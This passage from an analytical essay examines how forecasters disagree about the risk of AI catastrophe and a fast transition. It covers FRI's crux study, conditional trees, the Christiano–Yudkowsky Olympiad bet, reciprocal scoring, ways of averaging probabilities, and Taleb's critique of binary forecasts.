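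Other questions can widen a disagreement. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will, by 2030, have halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. A concerned participant with an estimate of 30% would lower it to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic in the typical pair wouldn't change their estimate either way. Both thought "no" was the more likely answer, so learning the answer is expected to increase their disagreement by about 10%.

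These figures depend on people correctly predicting how they would react to events that haven't happened. Many in the concerned group had said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet some of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments were paying more attention. Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median chance of catastrophe, if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events before 2030, was 37%, above the group's starting forecast of 25%. When participants had about an hour, the median was 17%, below the starting forecast. Small differences in wording may explain some of the change.

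Language models have a similar problem. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) had models name the cruxes of a forecast in advance, then compared many separate forecasts to find the factual questions on which they differed. In the examples from basketball and a possible airline bankruptcy, the two lists overlapped less than if the cruxes had been shuffled between them at random. People may do better, but comparing their stated cruxes with their later changes of mind would be a good test of FRI's method.

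### Conditional trees

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each crux separately, so they don't know how people would react if several surprising things happened together. FRI's conditional trees project addresses this by using experts' forecasts to build a tree of linked questions, chosen to reveal as much as possible about AI risk. Each answer leads to a new question, and forecasters give each probability assuming the earlier answers on that branch are true.

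Suppose a forecaster draws a tree of questions to estimate the chance of a fast transition by 2032. The first question is whether AI will do all of an AI company's coding by the end of 2028, and the forecaster gives this a 20% chance. If it does, the next question is whether AI progress will triple in speed in 2029. If it doesn't, a more useful question might be whether spending on AI chips will keep rising.

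| First answer | Second answer | Chance of this path | Chance of a transition on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding automated | Progress triples in speed | 8% | 30% |
| Coding automated | It doesn't | 12% | 5% |
| Coding not automated | Chip spending keeps rising | 48% | 1% |
| Coding not automated | It doesn't | 32% | 0.2% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 3.5%. A second forecaster gives automated coding a 2% chance instead of 20% but agrees with every other probability, and gets a total of 1.0%. A third also gives automated coding 20%, but puts the transition at only 1% and 0.5% on the two paths that follow from it, and gets a total of 0.7%.

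The second and third forecasters have similar totals, but they will diverge if AI automates coding by 2028. The second will rise to 15%, in agreement with the first, and the third will stay at 0.7%. A tree shows this difference years before the event. Its main drawback is the number of probabilities it requires. Ten yes-or-no questions in succession would create 1,024 paths, so FRI has to choose a few good questions, and the forecasts for the rarest paths will be the hardest to make.

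### Disagreements that depend on the definition

The participants in FRI's project disagreed by a factor of more than 100 about one event and hardly at all about others:

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptics' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| World output grows over 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 22 |
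| AI causes at least one of several severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| AI causes at least one of those harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 1.0 |

The severe harms are extinction, a halving of the population and a very large drop in human well-being. Many sceptics thought that AI could do terrible damage but that killing everyone would be extremely hard, so their forecasts rose steeply once the definition allowed survivors. The XPT medians show a similar but smaller effect. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The ratio between these forecasts is 5.6, compared with 8 for extinction.

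The growth forecast is the only one in the table that is directly about a fast transition. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so the two groups didn't overlap. Assuming a constant hazard from 2023, the medians imply ten-year chances of about 11% for the concerned group and 0.4% for the sceptics.

Knowing that such growth had occurred would not settle the dispute about catastrophe. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw rapid growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

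An online exchange between Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo shows how a definition can change the size of a dispute about the transition. Christiano said he had given fast takeoff a 30% chance in his original essay and was still near that figure. The essay's test for fast takeoff was whether output doubles in one year before it has doubled in four. Kokotajlo answered that he was at about 70%, but later explained that he had meant fast takeoff in an intuitive sense and would say about 85% under the doubling test.

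Comparing 30% with 70% therefore mixes two definitions. Compared with the odds at 30%, the odds are about five times as high at 70% and about 13 times as high at 85%. Kokotajlo's forecast rose under Christiano's test because AI could advance gradually for several years without doubling the world's output. Slow takeoff under that test requires companies to use early AI across the whole economy, and governments to let them, before much stronger AI arrives.

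### When AI arrives and what follows

Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Kokotajlo about takeoff speed came from their disagreement about when very powerful AI would arrive. Both thought that if it came within ten years, its effects would probably arrive quickly, since industry would have little time to grow around weaker systems. Christiano's median for the length of takeoff in that case was about a year, but he didn't think the arguments for early arrival justified a 20% chance within ten years. Kokotajlo trusted those arguments more than the ones for a slow takeoff, so he kept his early dates and expected a fast takeoff.

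In FRI's project, the two groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what would follow. Both expected AI to surpass people in most economically relevant fields this century (last row of the table). But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought some important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this only a 4% chance. Many of its members expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, and thought it could act through people and computer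 networks without robots.

This difference in speed explains why the two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years. The concerned group's median chance that the severe harms begin is 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% after that. The sceptics' medians are 7.6%, 12% and 20%. A ten-year forecast falls in the period before 2100, where the two groups differ most.

### Starting points and long arguments

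The groups also had different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived a great deal. The concerned group began with what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

Evidence multiplies odds, so two people who start with different probabilities will still disagree after interpreting the same evidence in the same way. An observation that moves one person from 0.1% to about 1% moves the other from 10% to 53%. The ratio between their odds stays at 111, while the gap between their probabilities grows from 10 to 52 percentage points. Two reasonable groups could therefore share the same evidence for eight weeks and end up as far apart as they began, or further.

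They also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. Several sceptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If there are six and each has a 50% chance, the probability of all six is 1.6%. Members of the concerned group replied that survival requires many things to go right. If there are six and each has an 80% chance, humanity has only a 26% chance of surviving.

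Each calculation treats one outcome as the default and requires the other to meet a series of conditions. Both can go wrong by treating related steps as independent or by leaving out other routes to the same result. People on both sides of the debate reason this way. Rob Bensinger, for example, listed the many conditions a four-year doubling would have to meet to come first when he explained why Yudkowsky doubts that it will.

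One of FRI's proposed cruxes gives the clearest sign that forecasters differ in what they count as evidence. The crux is a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030 that most people who have thought carefully about it accept. The median participant in each group gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median forecast of catastrophe would drop to 2% in the concerned group and stay at 0.1% among the sceptics, so the ratio between the groups would fall from 250 at the start of the project to 20.

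## What bets, peer scoring and averaging can do

Forecasters who can't persuade each other can still bet. Suppose Nina gives a fast transition a 10% chance of starting within ten years, and Omar gives it 1%. Nina offers to buy a ticket from Omar that pays her $100 if the transition starts in that time. She values the ticket at $10, and Omar expects to pay out $1 on average, so both expect to gain at any price in between. At $5.50, or odds of about 17 to 1 against, each expects to gain $4.50.

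### Why bets on a transition are rare

Omar would have to wait ten years for $4.50. If he has to deposit the other $94.50 as a guarantee, and could have earned 4% a year on it, he gives up about $45 in interest. Keeping the deposit in an investment fund would solve most of this problem, but the two bettors would have to arrange it.

The comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) show that locked-up funds are a problem even with play money. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, one trader pushed the price of a long-running AI question from 58% to 40%. The trader thought the bet was very good value but complained that it would tie up their funds. Proposed remedies included interest-free loans and extra markets on the question's price at a nearer date.

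A fast transition could also change what money is worth. If Nina expects it to make everyone rich, or to kill her, $100 afterwards may be worth no more to her than $10 is today. She will then pay at most $1 for the ticket, which is the least Omar will accept, so neither gains by trading. If Omar feels the same way about money, his minimum falls to 10 cents and they might trade at 50 cents. But someone who reads that price as a probability will think the bettors give the transition about a 0.5% chance, when Nina gives it 10% and Omar gives it 1%. Any doubt that Omar could or would pay after a transition lowers the price further.

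Nina can avoid this by taking the money first. Omar gives her $100 now, and she repays a larger sum in ten years unless the transition has come. An ordinary loan at 4% would return $148. Omar needs about $150 to cover his 1% chance of losing the money, and Nina would promise up to $164. But if Omar thinks there is a 10% chance that Nina won't repay even without a transition, he needs $166, which is more than she would promise.

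The terms of a bet can be just as hard to write. When Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet on economic growth, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky expects the world to end before growth like that appears, so he needed a way to win while he could still collect. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky should win once the world seemed too close to ending for four more years of progress, for example after a year of 50% growth that followed a year below 10%. He admitted this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would be paid only just before the end and could hardly win any other way before 2045.

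A bystander learns little even from a bet that runs smoothly. If ten years pass without a transition, the result favours Omar's 1% over Nina's 10% by a factor of only 1.1.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question about AI that would have an answer by 2025. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and Christiano published the terms of their bet the following February. The AI had to exist before the contest began and be able to win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed Olympiad test for AI.

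Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for that. They were betting for credibility, and the post mentions no money.

Some terms of the bet were open to dispute. The Grand Challenge required developers to publish the AI's code before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and said he would stand by his probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. On Manifold, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new AI could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest and by systems built before it.

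According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced after the 2025 contest that their models had solved five of the six problems, earning unofficial gold medals. In its announcement, which Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI reported a score of 35 out of 42 and described the system as an experimental research model that it would not release for months. A comment on Christiano's post says that he confirmed the result and that the Manifold market paid out on "yes".

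Under the open-source rule, OpenAI's unreleased model could not have won the bet for Yudkowsky. Another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, would pay out on "yes" only if the Grand Challenge or a separate AI Olympiad prize showed that an AI had won. Some traders paid 0.1 cents for a share that would pay a dollar if the answer was "yes", presumably because they expected neither organisation to declare a winner.

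Since 16% is twice 8%, the gold medal favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of 2. Without a gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's by 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano had said in advance that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit and no gold would earn Christiano an eighth of a bit, where each bit doubles the odds. A reader translated this into a money bet in which both men start with 1,000 units, and Christiano stakes 333 and Yudkowsky 37. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky ends up with twice as much as Christiano. Otherwise, Christiano ends up about 8% ahead.

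But a bystander mostly wants to know whose general view of AI is better, and the Olympiad is weak evidence of that. One commenter would have changed the odds between the two men by a factor of only 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 without one. After a gold, someone who began with even odds would be 51% confident in Yudkowsky, compared with 67% using the full factor of 2. Christiano largely accepted the criticism. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, so a bad forecast might reflect little more than a poor guess about Olympiad problems.

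Yudkowsky's forecast was also not distinctive. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%, though the XPT's experts, at 8.6%, were close to Christiano. If people with ordinary views of AI would have won the same bet, Yudkowsky's win is little evidence for his less ordinary views. The smaller adjustment therefore seems closer to right.

The result was more informative about AI than about the bettors. Christiano had planned to raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40% if an AI won gold, and his chance of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds. He gave gold only an 8% chance, so to be consistent he had to lower the 25% by just over one percentage point if no AI won it.

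### Rewarding people for predicting each other

A bet pays nothing until its question has an answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters immediately, even on questions that nobody will ever be able to answer. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group and wins a larger prize the closer they come. The organiser then uses the median of all the predictions as the forecast.

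The method relies on what people expect of the other group. If Nina thinks its members will research the question carefully and answer honestly, her best guess about their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. But if she expects them to be lazy, she should predict their lazy answer instead. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three will always do the serious modelling, and expects anyone else who does it to reach the same number, only the careful answer remains stable.

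To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In one, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes would win $100 each. In another, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the last, the researchers drew the winners at random. These are the median errors in each group, measured from the average of the randomly rewarded group, so lower numbers are better:

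| Reward | Error of people's central forecasts | Error across their whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| For matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| For matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| At random | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who tried to match the panel were as accurate on their central forecasts as people who tried to match the outcome, but did slightly worse across the whole range, including their 5% and 95% points. Both groups clearly beat the people with no reason to be accurate.

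This is good evidence that predicting other people's forecasts can motivate careful work, but the test was easier than forecasting a fast transition. The questions resolved in less than four weeks, and nobody had to judge a rare event. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing to match the real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate. When a question has no answer for decades, the people whose forecasts are being predicted are also guessing what their peers will say.

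In August 2020 the researchers had tried the method without such a panel. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid deaths under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of lives saved in 2020. Despite this agreement, the forecasters underestimated deaths in both 2020 and 2021. Their combined median for 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and there were almost 317,000 by the end of September.

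That is the main objection to reciprocal scoring. If most forecasters share an error, the method pays people who see it to repeat it. A small change to the researchers' own model shows how. Suppose Nina cares about being right, with weight $a$, and about the prize, with weight $b$. Her own estimate is $q$, and she expects the others to say $m$. If her losses grow with the squared distance from each, her best report is

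$$f=\frac{a\,q+b\,m}{a+b}.$$

Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so Nina expects the others to agree with her and reports $q$. But if she believes 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about being right, she reports 2.8%. A larger prize encourages her to work harder but also pulls her report closer to 1%.

The researchers reply that people with strong records are usually well calibrated, so nobody should expect them to be biased. They also think large teams will keep useful facts from being overlooked. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. In the survey after the Covid exercise, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said their reports had differed only slightly.

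These answers are less convincing for a fast transition. The participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration knew each other's arguments and still disagreed, so Nina may expect the other group to have the same facts and still say 1%. Good short-range forecasting records don't help much either, because accuracy in the XPT hardly correlated with people's estimates of risks by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends the method for forecasts of this kind. An organiser who uses it should also ask each person for their own probability. Nobody can score those answers yet, but they show how many people were suppressing a disagreement.

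### Ways of averaging

Someone who has forecasts of 10% and 0.1% may want to combine them into one number. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{999}}\approx\frac{1}{94.8},$$

which is a probability of about 1.04%. The two methods differ by nearly a factor of five, so it matters which assumptions justify each.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the forecasters has the right probability and you have no idea which, as with two equally likely hazard rates. The mean depends almost entirely on the higher forecast. If the lower one fell from 0.1% to one in a billion, the mean would still be about 5%.

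The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if both forecasters are estimating the same probability from the same evidence and making random errors. If each is as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low, their errors tend to cancel when you multiply the two odds and take the square root.

The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence more simply. Suppose both forecasters learn something that multiplies the odds by 10. Their forecasts rise from 10% and 0.1% to 52.6% and 0.99%, and the geometric mean of the new odds gives 9.5%, the same as applying the evidence to the old average. With the arithmetic mean, applying the evidence to the old average of 5.05% gives 34.7%, but averaging the two new forecasts gives only 26.8%. If one forecaster has the right probability, 34.7% is correct, because the evidence was more likely under the higher forecast and that forecaster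 should get more weight afterwards. The plain average still weights both forecasters equally.

But the geometric mean of odds can give the wrong total when an event can happen in several ways. Suppose two people agree that a fast transition has a 10% chance. One gives 9.9% to a transition driven by software and 0.1% to one driven by robots, and the other gives the reverse. The geometric mean gives each route a probability of 1.04%, so the total is about 2.1%, although both people said 10%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 5% for each route, which gives the correct total.

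It also gives anyone who answers zero a veto. If nine people say 10% and the tenth says 0%, the arithmetic mean is 9% but the geometric mean is 0%. Replacing the zero with a small number avoids the veto, but the choice of number matters:

| Number used in place of 0% | Geometric mean of the ten forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.2% |
| One in a million | 3.4% |
| One in a billion | 1.7% |

Most people who type zero have no view on whether they mean one in a million or one in a billion. It is better to ask them or use the median, which is 10% here whatever the tenth person meant.

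Averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious, so tournament organisers often push them away from 50%. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that the Good Judgment Project beat a simple average of the crowd partly by tuning the algorithms that combined its forecasts. But the right direction to adjust depends on where the forecasters started, and for rare events, away from 50% can be the wrong direction.

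For example, suppose two people both start at 1%. Each finds separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 5, and each reports 4.8%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 25 and report 20%. The average of the two reports is 4.8%, and the usual adjustment, raising the odds to the power 1.5, lowers it to 1.1%. If the two had started at 10% and found separate evidence against the event, the same adjustment would have correctly lowered the average. The adjustment should move the average away from the shared starting point, and only to the extent that the evidence was separate.

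People who disagree about a fast transition have mostly seen the same evidence, so there is little reason to adjust their average in either direction. They often disagree about which picture of the world is right, which favours the arithmetic mean. But the effects of question format show that small probabilities are also very noisy, which favours the geometric mean. Since neither mean is clearly better, anyone who publishes an average should report both, along with the individual forecasts.

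### When a factor of ten changes what to do

Often nobody needs to settle the disagreement before acting. Take again the precaution that is sure to prevent a billion-dollar loss. Going by average losses alone, Nina would pay up to $100 million for it at 10%, and Omar up to $10 million at 1%:

| Cost of the precaution | Nina (10%) | Omar (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Take it | Take it |
| $40 million | Take it | Don't |
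| $200 million | Don't | Don't |

The tenfold difference between their forecasts affects only the decision about the $40 million precaution. The method of averaging also affects that decision. The arithmetic mean of the forecasts is 5.5%, which justifies spending up to $55 million, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2% and a limit of $32 million. If the precaution would prevent only half of the damage, all these limits fall by half.

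The cost of a precaution is worth estimating before anyone spends years trying to find out whether the probability of a disaster is 1% or 10%. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 after raising the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. The answer depends on which measures cost more than the expected loss at 1% but less than the expected loss at 10%.

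### When losses have no clear limit

The calculation above fixes the damage at a billion dollars, but the damage from wars, pandemics and perhaps fast transitions varies. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes yes-or-no outcomes from exposures to losses of varying size. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, have since disagreed about how useful a yes-or-no probability is when losses vary.

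Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects to multiplying the probability of passing a threshold by the loss at the threshold. If $X$ is the loss and $K$ the threshold, the expected loss from events above $K$ is

$$K\,P(X>K)+\int_K^{\infty}P(X>x)\,dx.$$

The simple multiplication gives only the first term. For a distribution like the bell curve, the second term is relatively small when the threshold is high, because events that pass it rarely pass it by much. But some quantities have "fat tails", in which the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as fast as $x^{-\alpha}$. The full expected loss is then $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the first term, which is twice the first term if $\alpha$ is 2 and nearly eight times if it is 1.15. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

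In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) put pandemic deaths in the infinite group and dismissed forecasting tournaments as a "masquerade" for risks of this kind. They recommend studying how fast the tail falls, which researchers can estimate from past extremes even when no one can predict the next event. They also want evidence that something is harmless before people accept it, but only where the danger could spread and multiply through a whole system, because they agree that some warnings are frivolous.

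Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments were not designed to measure extreme risks and mostly left out very unlikely events. They accept that the benefits of selecting and training forecasters may shrink toward zero as events become rarer. But they argue that Taleb's approach needs probabilities too, because without some judgment of how likely a danger is, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

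They see the two programmes as complementary. Better forecasters can catch the same number of real threats with fewer false alarms, and policymakers can then decide how many false alarms to tolerate. In an illustration based on earlier tournament results, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats also raise false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters who catch the same share.

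Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reply in *The Probability Conflation* that the programmes are not complementary when tails are fat. A change in the shape of the tail can make large losses less frequent but larger on average. For instance, the chance of a loss above a billion dollars might fall from 1% to 0.5% while the average size of such a loss rises from $1.2 billion to $7.7 billion. The expected loss would then more than triple, from $12 million to $38 million. They also ask whether revising the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would alter any practical decision.

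A small change in the probability probably wouldn't alter most decisions, because few precautions cost an amount between two such similar expected losses. A change from 1% to 10% alters many more. Taleb and his co-authors go too far when they claim that skill at predicting the probability gives no information about the expected loss. If the average loss above the threshold stays the same, ten times the probability means ten times the expected loss.

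The formula also contains yes-or-no probabilities, because the integral adds up the chance of exceeding every higher threshold. Forecasters could therefore give the chance of losses above one billion dollars, ten billion, a hundred billion and so on. Taleb points out that matching the integral exactly would take infinitely many such questions. When $\alpha$ is 1, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expected loss, so a list that stops too soon can miss most of it. Nobody can check a forecaster's record at the highest thresholds, either.

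Taleb's alternative is also hard to apply to a fast transition. Historians can count the dead in many past wars and pandemics, but modern records contain no fast transition from which to estimate a tail. Someone preparing for one has to judge both its probability and its size. Human extinction is an exception on size because it would kill everyone alive, so a yes-or-no question fits it.
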